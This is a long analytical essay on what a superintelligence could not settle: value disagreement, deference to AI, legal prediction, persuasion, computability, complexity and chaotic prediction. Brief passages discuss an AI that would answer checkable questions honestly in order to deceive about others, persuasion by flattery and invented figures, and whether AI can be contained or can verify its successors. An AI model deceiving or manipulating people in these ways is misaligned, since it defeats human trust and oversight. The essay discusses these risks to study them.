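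Yudkowsky's case for the method's fairness has a weakness. He imagined members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence and asked what advice he and they would give each other. He thought each side would tell the other to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. The terrorists could accept this because they expect everyone who learns enough to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky does not expect this, and he remarked that he would not want such programmers to look ahead and discover that everybody ends up an atheist. So the two sides can agree on the procedure only because they predict opposite results. A believer who learned the result today might still reject it, because he would not have had the thousand years of reflection that supposedly changed his mind.

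### Would reflection bring people to the same place?

Coherent extrapolated volition works best if people's values move closer together as they learn and think. There is some reason to expect this. Two people may argue about legalizing euthanasia only because they disagree about what would happen if it were legal, and a superintelligence could help settle that. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good.

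Forethought argues that this agreement is shallower than it looks. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what they are for. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires will both support a cure for malaria. But if technology let each of them design an ideal life, the first might choose endless, uniform bliss with hardly any desires, and the second would consider that life nearly worthless.

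People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model this mathematically, with each person's views drifting at random from a common starting point. The expected distance between two people then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls people's views towards a particular position, which a moral realist would deny. It shows that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but not that people would in fact drift apart.

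The essay therefore considers moral realism separately. If there are moral truths, they may be strange and demanding, and people might learn them without wanting to act on them. If moral beliefs do motivate the people who hold them, people might avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

If there are no such truths, there is even less reason to expect agreement. Two people could both become utilitarians who care only about pleasure and still have to decide which of countless possible experiences, many of which no one has ever had, are the most pleasurable. They would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far from their present selves they were willing to go. Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they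 would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often now.

Superintelligent advisers might not do much to reduce disagreement about values, because people would choose the advisers. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, but seldom ask whether it is wrong. People might also reject the values that long reflection would lead them to. Few would cancel a partner's birthday present because they suspected that, after countless years of thought, they would see no reason to put their partner before a stranger.

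The historical record is mixed. The World Values Survey found that countries tend to move towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. But a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this study but had not checked it.

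Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it unlikely that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. But they are asking whether people would agree closely enough to produce a future nearly as good as possible, a standard they think very few futures would meet. People need far less agreement than that to run a health service or ban a poison. A superintelligence could end many of today's moral disputes even if it left people deeply divided about the best use of distant galaxies.

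### Disagreements that knowledge does not remove

Some political disputes would probably survive even so. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls attributed disagreement among reasonable people who argue honestly to what he called the "burdens of judgment". The evidence is often complicated, and important concepts are vague. People give different weight to the same considerations, partly because they have lived different lives, and no society has room for every value.

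A superintelligence could sort out the evidence and point out where two people use a word differently. It could tell a nurse and a police officer exactly how many crimes a surveillance system would prevent and how often it would record innocent people. They might accept every figure and still disagree about how much privacy a prevented burglary is worth. A moral realist may reply that this question has a correct answer. But Rawls asked how people who cannot prove such answers to each other can live under the same laws. He looked for political principles that they could all support, each for their own reasons.

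Other conflicts involve no difference in moral outlook. If two sisters inherit a house and each wants to live in it, they may agree about its value, about the law and about how much it means to both of them. Greater wealth could solve this problem by providing an identical second house, but however wealthy a society becomes, two religions cannot each have sole possession of the same holy site, and two candidates cannot both win the same presidential election.

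More knowledge can even create conflict, because some agreements depend on uncertainty. Suppose one person in a group of a hundred will need treatment that costs $50,000, and nobody knows who. Everyone has a selfish reason to pay $500 into a common fund, since almost anyone would rather lose $500 for certain than risk losing $50,000. If an AI then identifies the person who will fall ill, the other 99 have a selfish reason to leave the fund.

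### When should people defer to the machine?

People who cannot work out the right answer might accept the AI's. Bostrom argued for this in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes his argument that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so people should defer to them whenever feasible. Patients defer to surgeons for much the same reason.

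The argument is about what the machine believes, but people would only know what it tells them. They need evidence that it is honest as well as competent, and Bayes's rule shows how much honesty matters. Suppose people living near a planned nuclear waste store think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is safe, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI that judges such questions correctly 99 per cent of the time tells them that it is safe.

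| What the residents think of the AI | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the store is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest, right 99% of the time | 99 | 96% |
| 10% chance that it would say "safe" regardless, otherwise honest and right 99% of the time | 9.1 | 69% |
| 10% chance that it would say "safe" regardless, otherwise honest and never wrong | 10 | 71% |

Making the AI infallible raises the residents' confidence by only two percentage points. As long as they see a 10 per cent chance that it would call the waste store safe regardless of the truth, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10. To convince them, its makers would have to provide better evidence of its honesty. A record of correct answers to checkable questions is weak evidence, because an AI that meant to deceive them about the store would have good reason to answer those questions truthfully.

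An AI's competence is also hard to establish on moral questions. Engineers can compare its predictions about a bridge with what happens to the bridge, but nobody has a list of confirmed moral answers to test it against. An AI that had cured cancer would have earned a great deal of trust about medicine without showing that it knew how to weigh the interests of animals against those of people. It could still offer moral arguments, but people who judged those arguments for themselves would not be deferring to it.

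### The law as a test case

Courts have to reach verdicts whether or not people agree about values, and the legal scholar Benjamin Alarie of the University of Toronto has predicted that AI will remove the uncertainty from their work. He proposed a "legal singularity" in 2016. Eliot (2020), in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*, quotes him as defining it as the point when far more data and much better methods of inference "make legal uncertainty obsolete". Alarie called the result "complete law". He took the term "singularity" from Kurzweil, but his version does not require an intelligence explosion, and Eliot expects it to come gradually.

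Suppose a woman starting a delivery company wants to know whether the law will treat her drivers as employees. Today a lawyer might tell her "probably not". In the future Alarie describes, software that had learned from every relevant case would give her a definite answer before she hired anyone. She and her drivers would have no reason to go to court, because both would know who would win. That would benefit people, especially those who cannot afford a lawyer.

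Christopher Markou and Simon Deakin replied in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2020) that law has no fixed set of answers for a more powerful computer to find. Courts adapt legal categories as society changes, by hearing people dispute what those categories mean. A system that learns from past decisions can extend the pattern in them, but part of a judge's work is to decide when the pattern should change. If judges adopted the software's forecasts as their rulings, later versions would learn from earlier versions' forecasts.

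In 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered whether Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage. Their written contracts described them as independent contractors, but the court ruled for the drivers, mainly because Parliament had passed the legislation to protect people in a weak bargaining position, and companies could defeat that purpose if their own contracts settled the matter. A good enough AI might have predicted the ruling, but someone with the authority to decide the case would still have had to judge what the law was for.

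Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, made a different objection in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019). He accepts that software works well where both the law and the facts are clear, as when it helps millions of people file their taxes. But he argues that someone who loses a case is entitled to an explanation in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for the decision, and to a chance to appeal. Without these, even a perfectly accurate verdict would lack legitimacy. This objection does not depend on any weakness in the machine, so it would apply to a superintelligence too.

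Alarie's supporters could reply that legislators would remain free to change any rule they disliked, and the software would then apply the new rule at once. That seems right, but it means the disagreement would continue in parliament. A tenant who knows for certain that the law allows her landlord to evict her may still think the law is unjust and campaign against it, perhaps with more energy because she cannot hope to win in court.

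### Reasons, compromise, persuasion and force

Suppose a town is arguing about whether to close its main street to cars. An AI might show that closing the street would not hurt the shops, which would give shopkeepers who had worried about losing customers a good reason to change their minds. It might suggest closing the street only at weekends, which both sides could accept without changing their views. It might win the shopkeepers over with flattery and invented figures. Or the people who control the AI could put up barriers and ignore the complaints. All four would quiet the argument, but only the first would give anyone a reason to think that the right side had won.

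Experiments have begun to measure how well AI can persuade people with reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims and found 99.2 per cent true and none false. The result was encouraging because many people had assumed that such believers could not be reasoned with. But the disputes were about facts, such as who killed President Kennedy, and most of the participants whose belief weakened still gave the theory some credence.

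Compromise may be more promising when the dispute is about values. Forethought points out that groups with different values can trade. If most people want a pleasant version of ordinary human life and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade is harder between groups who care about the same thing in incompatible ways. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover paid him.

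Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, small groups discussed questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each member wrote down an opinion, the AI drafted statements that the whole group might support, and it revised the leading one after members criticized it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided question. This is a useful improvement but a very small step towards ending disagreement. The mediator did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

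Persuasion produces larger effects, which do not depend on the AI being right. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Further training to persuade made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Adapting the message to the individual made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate.

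In experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues found that AI could also shift people's choice of candidate (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The same technology pushed people in whichever direction the researchers chose. If rival groups each had a persuasive superintelligence, the population might become more divided. If only one group had it, any resulting agreement would mostly be evidence of who controlled it.

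Force can also produce agreement that eventually becomes sincere. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy as a religious practice for much of the nineteenth century despite intense pressure from the US government to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons today disapprove of it without being forced to.

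## What could no reasoning machine prove or compute?

Even if people accepted every answer a superintelligence gave, there would still be questions it could not answer, including some in mathematics, where thought alone can settle so much. Logicians have proved this for any machine that follows a program, however fast the machine or clever the program.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for an exception will stop if there is one and run forever if there is none. A method that could tell in advance whether any given program stops would therefore settle the conjecture, along with many other questions. The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer questions of this kind for every program.

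1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether that program stops on that input.
2. Someone could then write a program D that uses H. Given the text of a program, D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
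3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D stops, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops.
4. H is wrong either way, so there is no such program as H.

The proof shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. It doesn't show that any particular program is beyond understanding, and people often prove that a given program will or won't stop.

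Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. His first incompleteness theorem shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. Turing's result explains why, at least for axioms that prove only truths. If such axioms settled whether every program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs in order until it found the one it needed. Gödel's second theorem shows that a set of axioms meeting the first theorem's conditions cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can add an undecided statement as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave other statements undecided.

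Work on very small programs shows roughly where the limits of proof begin. In 2024 an online collaboration finished determining which five-state Turing machines (simplified computers with five internal settings) eventually stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. But Aaronson and Adam Yedidia had already described a 7,910-state machine that cannot be proved to run forever from the standard axioms of mathematics, although it does run forever if those axioms and some stronger ones are consistent. Others have since found much smaller examples. A superintelligence could extend the classification beyond five states, and might find convincing new axioms that extended it further, but there would always be machines it couldn't classify.

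In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result about stopping to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the word "yes" at some point. No program can decide correctly for all programs whether they have such a property. For example, any program P can be turned into a new program that first runs P silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so a perfect test for printing "yes" would also be a perfect test for stopping, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

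In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody could build a general test for whether an AI will cause harm. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that Rice's theorem does not in general show whether a trait such as being moral or contained is undecidable. The theorem covers only properties that two programs must share if they produce the same results, and many of the properties people want in an AI may not meet that condition. Engineers also don't have to judge every possible program, because they can write one in a form that makes a proof possible and refuse to run any program that lacks a proof.

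Fox argues that a superintelligence almost certainly could not escape the limits of computability by inventing a different kind of computer. As far as anyone knows, everything physical obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. A new machine might therefore be much faster, but it would not compute anything that a Turing machine can't. This is a thesis about physics, not a theorem, so a new theory of physics could overturn it.

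All these limits concern either questions with infinitely many cases or what follows from a fixed set of axioms. They don't stop an AI from working out whether a bridge will hold a lorry, or from finding the best move in chess. Chess has finitely many positions, so a computer could in principle go through them all, though in practice this may take far too long.

### No learner succeeds in every world

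The trick behind program D also works against machines that learn. In *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used it to show that no computable method of learning succeeds in every computable world.

A simple learner might predict each binary digit in a sequence by choosing whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. An opponent who knows this rule can always supply the other digit. The learner first predicts 0, so the opponent writes 1. The learner then predicts 1, so the opponent writes 0, which makes a tie, and the cycle repeats. The learner gets every digit wrong, even though the resulting sequence of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on is an easy pattern to notice.

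A better learner would notice the alternation, but the opponent could apply the same recipe to the better learner. If a computer can calculate the learner's predictions, it can also calculate the sequence of their opposites. Every computable learner therefore has a computable sequence on which it is always wrong. Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner that starts with every possible program as a hypothesis, eventually predicts every computable sequence well. It escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can calculate its predictions, so no AI that someone could build can guarantee the same success.

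It gives up little in ordinary life, because nature is unlikely to behave like this opponent or Belot's prankster, but a rival with a copy of the AI might.

### Two machines that study each other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit that doesn't depend on computers. He defined an inference device as anything that someone can set up to consider a question and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees the right answer.

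Suppose two such devices, A and B, each answer by turning a lamp on for yes and leaving it off for no. They are independent, meaning that any setting of one can occur with any setting of the other. If A can infer B's answers, it has a setting for the question "is B's lamp on?" that makes A's lamp always match B's. If B can infer A's answers, it has a setting for "is A's lamp off?" that makes B's lamp always the opposite of A's. Both settings can occur at once, and then the lamps would have to match and differ, which is impossible. So at most one of the devices can infer the other, and two independent devices can't both infer everything. Even a single device has no setting that lets it correctly answer "is your own lamp off?"

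Wolpert's result holds whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the devices have. It applies equally to predicting the future, observing the present and remembering the past. If several superintelligences exist at the same time and are independent in Wolpert's sense, at most one of them could correctly answer every question about all the others. The theorem is very narrow, though, because one contrived question is enough to produce a failure. Two devices that can't answer every question about each other could still be right about almost everything else.

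### Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

These limits matter more in practice when an AI redesigns itself, because it has to evaluate another reasoner much like itself. Rice's theorem means it can't have a perfect test for whether an arbitrary new program will work better. It can still choose particular improvements it can check. Proving that its successor will always act well is a harder problem.

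The problem comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and to any statement P. If the system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. So the system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P's truth only when it can already prove P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable here, then P is true", and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original one does not prove P. The original system fails to prove P exactly when adding "P is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. "P is false" therefore contradicts the original axioms, which means that they prove P.

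Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an AI runs a power grid and changes a setting only after proving that the change is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI knows that its successor will make only changes it has proved safe. To conclude that those changes will be safe, the AI has to prove that any change its own axioms prove safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a given change only if it can prove outright that the change is safe. It would have to check every possible change in advance, and a faster successor would then be of little use.

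The AI could give the successor weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would then face the same problem with its own successor. If each generation has to drop one level of strength, an AI that starts at level ten runs out after ten generations, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered them only partial solutions, and they left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities.

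The obstacle affects only agents that require proof, and nobody builds AI that way now. Companies test a new model and release it if the results are good enough, much as mathematicians rely on arithmetic although arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI could do the same with its redesigns, but small risks would add up over many generations. If each redesign had a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that later versions kept, the chance of at least one such fault in a thousand redesigns would be about 63 per cent.

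### Betting on what nobody has proved

An AI that can't prove a statement may still have good reasons to think it likely. Standard probability theory can't easily represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a perfectly rational reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. Such a reasoner could not assign a 10 per cent chance to a very distant digit of pi being 7, because the definition of pi already determines that digit.

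In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements before it has worked out whether they are true. They treat a statement's probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Each day the algorithm prices every statement it is considering, and a growing collection of simple trading programs searches for mispriced tickets. If the tickets for "this digit is a 7" always cost 30 cents, a trader could profit by selling them, since only about one in ten pays out. The algorithm sets its prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

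Much sensible behaviour follows from this requirement. The price of a provable statement approaches $1, and the price of a refutable one approaches zero. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a series of distant digits, the price for each possible value settles near 10 cents. The method also works for statements about its own prices, such as a daily series of the form "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Any fixed price below 50 cents would make the statement true and the price too low, while a fixed price of 50 cents or more would make the statement false and the price too high. The prices settle so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can profit from the difference.

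A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later probabilities. Löb's theorem rules out a similar kind of trust for an agent that requires proof. But the inductor stays uncertain about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, whose probabilities remain strictly between 0 and 1 forever, and there is no general guarantee of how soon its other probabilities will become accurate. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. A superintelligence with a faster version could assign a sensible probability to an unproved conjecture, but it would still need a proof to become certain.

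### Problems that are only too slow to solve

A computer could answer most of the mathematical questions people care about if it ran for long enough. Complexity theory studies how long that would take, and mainly how the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. A computer can manage *n*² steps even for quite large problems, but 2ⁿ steps soon exceed what any computer could do.

Some of this difficulty has been proved. For example, perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. But most of it is conjectured, because researchers have failed for decades to find a fast method. In the autumn of 2026, AI showed how unreliable such failures can be as evidence that no fast method exists.

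One such conjecture was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A standard method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places requires about *n*³ steps. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude had discovered. The two researchers had tried a similar approach without success.

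Researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into a problem about finding triangles in a network. They took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, because a fast way to solve it would also solve the others quickly. Claude's algorithm solved a version of the triangle problem quickly, and the old conversions then gave faster methods for dozens of problems.

The gains were extremely small.

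| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Size at which the steps would halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | about 10³⁷⁶ numbers |
| Shortest routes between all pairs | 3 | 2.9995 | about 10⁶⁰² places |

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The last column also ignores the new algorithms' fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The result was still important because it removed a supposed barrier, and others went further within weeks. The October paper reported no such gain for finding four or more numbers that add up to zero. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd quantity of numbers in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, and found a simpler method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain.

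The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a more famous conjecture, was also disproved in October. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of setting *n* variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is true, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that the time needed must grow exponentially with *n*. The time taken by algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic grows very slightly more slowly than that. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that many results that depended on the hypothesis still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker conjecture from 1990. The new algorithms will make no noticeable difference on a real computer. According to Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, even an improved version of Anthropic's method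 beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems only when the number of variables has more than two billion digits.

AI has also proved limits that were previously only suspected. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, can't be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication, even when intermediate results are reused. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The determinant, which differs from the permanent only in some plus and minus signs, is easy to compute.

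The next day OpenAI proved a limit on multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, a basic operation in AI. The best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, at least for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations. The mathematician William Gasarch wrote in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove such a thing. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled colleagues who had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Experts had therefore underestimated the difficulty of multiplying tables, after overestimating that of 3SUM.

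### Where P versus NP stands

The greatest open question in the field is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Checking a completed Sudoku takes seconds, while solving one can take an hour. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that neither the 3-SAT algorithms nor the theorem about the permanent settles the question.

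Settling whether P equals NP might change less than people expect. A proof that they are equal could describe a method that is efficient in theory but too slow to use, as Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) notes. A proof that they differ would show that no method is fast on every case of the hardest NP problems, but the cases people need to solve could still be easy.

The travelling salesman problem, one of those hardest problems, illustrates the difference. It asks for the shortest round trip through a list of places. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter by even 0.01 per cent, so Helsgaun's would already have been good enough for a delivery company. In May 2004 they proved that it was the best possible, after computations that would have taken a single machine about 85 years.

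### Do hard problems keep every mind near the human level?

Some writers think that computational difficulty limits AI much more tightly. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems surround any intelligence, so even a superintelligence would be limited by them just as people are. Its first example is the travelling salesman problem. The essay acknowledges that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but it relies heavily on the belief that they do.

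*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, answers this kind of argument. Theorems about difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which an agent seldom needs. By 2007, programs had found a round trip through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. An AI can also change the problem; for example, a warehouse robot that sees badly can follow markings on the floor. Two agents that face the same exponential growth in difficulty can still differ enormously in speed because of the quality of their hardware and code, which the theorems ignore.

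Encryption is a better example for Pebblebed, because cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to break in nearly every case, not just the worst one, and an approximate key is useless. An AI far more intelligent than any person could still be unable to read a well-encrypted message, although no one has proved that any widely used cipher is that strong. Gwern points out, however, that spies rarely bother to solve the mathematical problem. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and stole keys. Hard problems would therefore contain an AI only if it had no way around them.

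Ramez Naam has used complexity to challenge the idea of runaway self-improvement. He calculated that if designing a mind gets harder with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only one 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern notes that this holds the available computing power fixed. The calculation also assumes that each design starts from scratch. If the AI can build on earlier work, and the total effort needed to reach a level of intelligence is the square of that level, then an AI that puts in effort in proportion to its intelligence will gain the same amount every year, without accelerating or reaching a limit.

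The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised the more basic objection that no increase in performance will make an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agreed, but replied that a machine can be superintelligent without solving such problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that humans are unlikely to be near the ceiling of possible intelligence, because evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and run it on food, while a machine could fill a warehouse. Aaronson made a similar point about P and NP, in a passage that Gwern quotes: robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast solution to every hard problem.

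These replies are convincing because the limits apply to people as well. No human can solve the halting problem or prove every truth of arithmetic, so a machine with the same limits may still be far ahead of us. The theorems do refute omniscience, because some well-defined questions would remain unanswerable for any machine, however often it improved itself. But they don't rule out superintelligence, and they give little reason to doubt near-omniscience, because few decisions depend on whether an arbitrary program will stop.

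## What would a superintelligence still be unable to predict?

Decisions rarely depend on whether a program will stop, but they nearly always depend on what will happen next. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. A superintelligence would come closer to this than people do, but how much closer depends on how fast small errors grow and whether anyone is trying to be unpredictable.

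### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out how small errors grow in an idealized pinball machine. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and a gap *L* of 5 cm to the next. Suppose two balls set off towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart. They hit its curved edge at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. The angle between their new paths is at least twice the starting distance divided by *R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before, which is five times. The same thing happens at every bounce:

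*error after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × starting error*

If the starting error is the width of an atom, it grows like this:

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm (10⁻¹⁰ m) |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | 2.4 cm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball that is predicted to hit the middle of the disk might miss it altogether. The error comes from not knowing exactly where the ball started, rather than from ignorance of the rules. Anyone who knew the exact starting point could draw the path with a ruler and compass.

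Better instruments help little. A player who measured the ball's position a thousand times more finely could predict only about four more bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce and 5⁴ is 625. Another thousandfold improvement would add about four more. Systems in which errors multiply in this way are called chaotic.

Quantum mechanics limits even a perfect instrument. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its velocity must be. Past a certain point, a more exact starting position therefore makes the later path less predictable. Heninger puts that point at about the width of an atom, which is too large for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball rolling at a metre per second, it is around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times smaller. Because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce, this correction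 only raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22. In a real machine, heat, air and flaws in the steel would spoil the prediction sooner. A quantum calculation would not remove the limit, because it would give only the probability of finding the ball in each part of the machine.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that an intellect with unlimited computing power that still had to obey the laws of physics would far surpass people at many tasks, but could not make most detailed long-range predictions about chaotic systems. It could still predict some things about them. For example, a good model could predict what share of a thousand balls will leave the disks on the left, even though nobody can predict where a particular ball will be after 30 bounces. In more complicated systems, even such averages can change unpredictably.

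Heninger and Johnson are less sure about people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable. Whether a whole brain can amplify a chance event at the atomic scale into a different decision is still an open question.

### How firm is the two-week limit on weather forecasts?

Weather is the best-known chaotic system, and for decades meteorologists believed that nobody could forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could not extend the limit indefinitely. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so errors in the eddies grow faster and then spread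 to the storms. Each improvement in measurement would therefore gain less time than the one before, whereas a pinball player gains four bounces from every thousandfold improvement until quantum effects intervene. If the first improvement in weather measurement gained a week, the second half a week, the third a quarter and so on, no number of improvements would gain more than two weeks in total.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on past weather. For each of 732 moments in 2020, they started the model from a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, compared its forecast with the actual weather, and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as the errors such reconstructions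 usually contain. They reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In 61 longer forecasts, useful skill lasted for 27.5 days, and traces of skill for 33.

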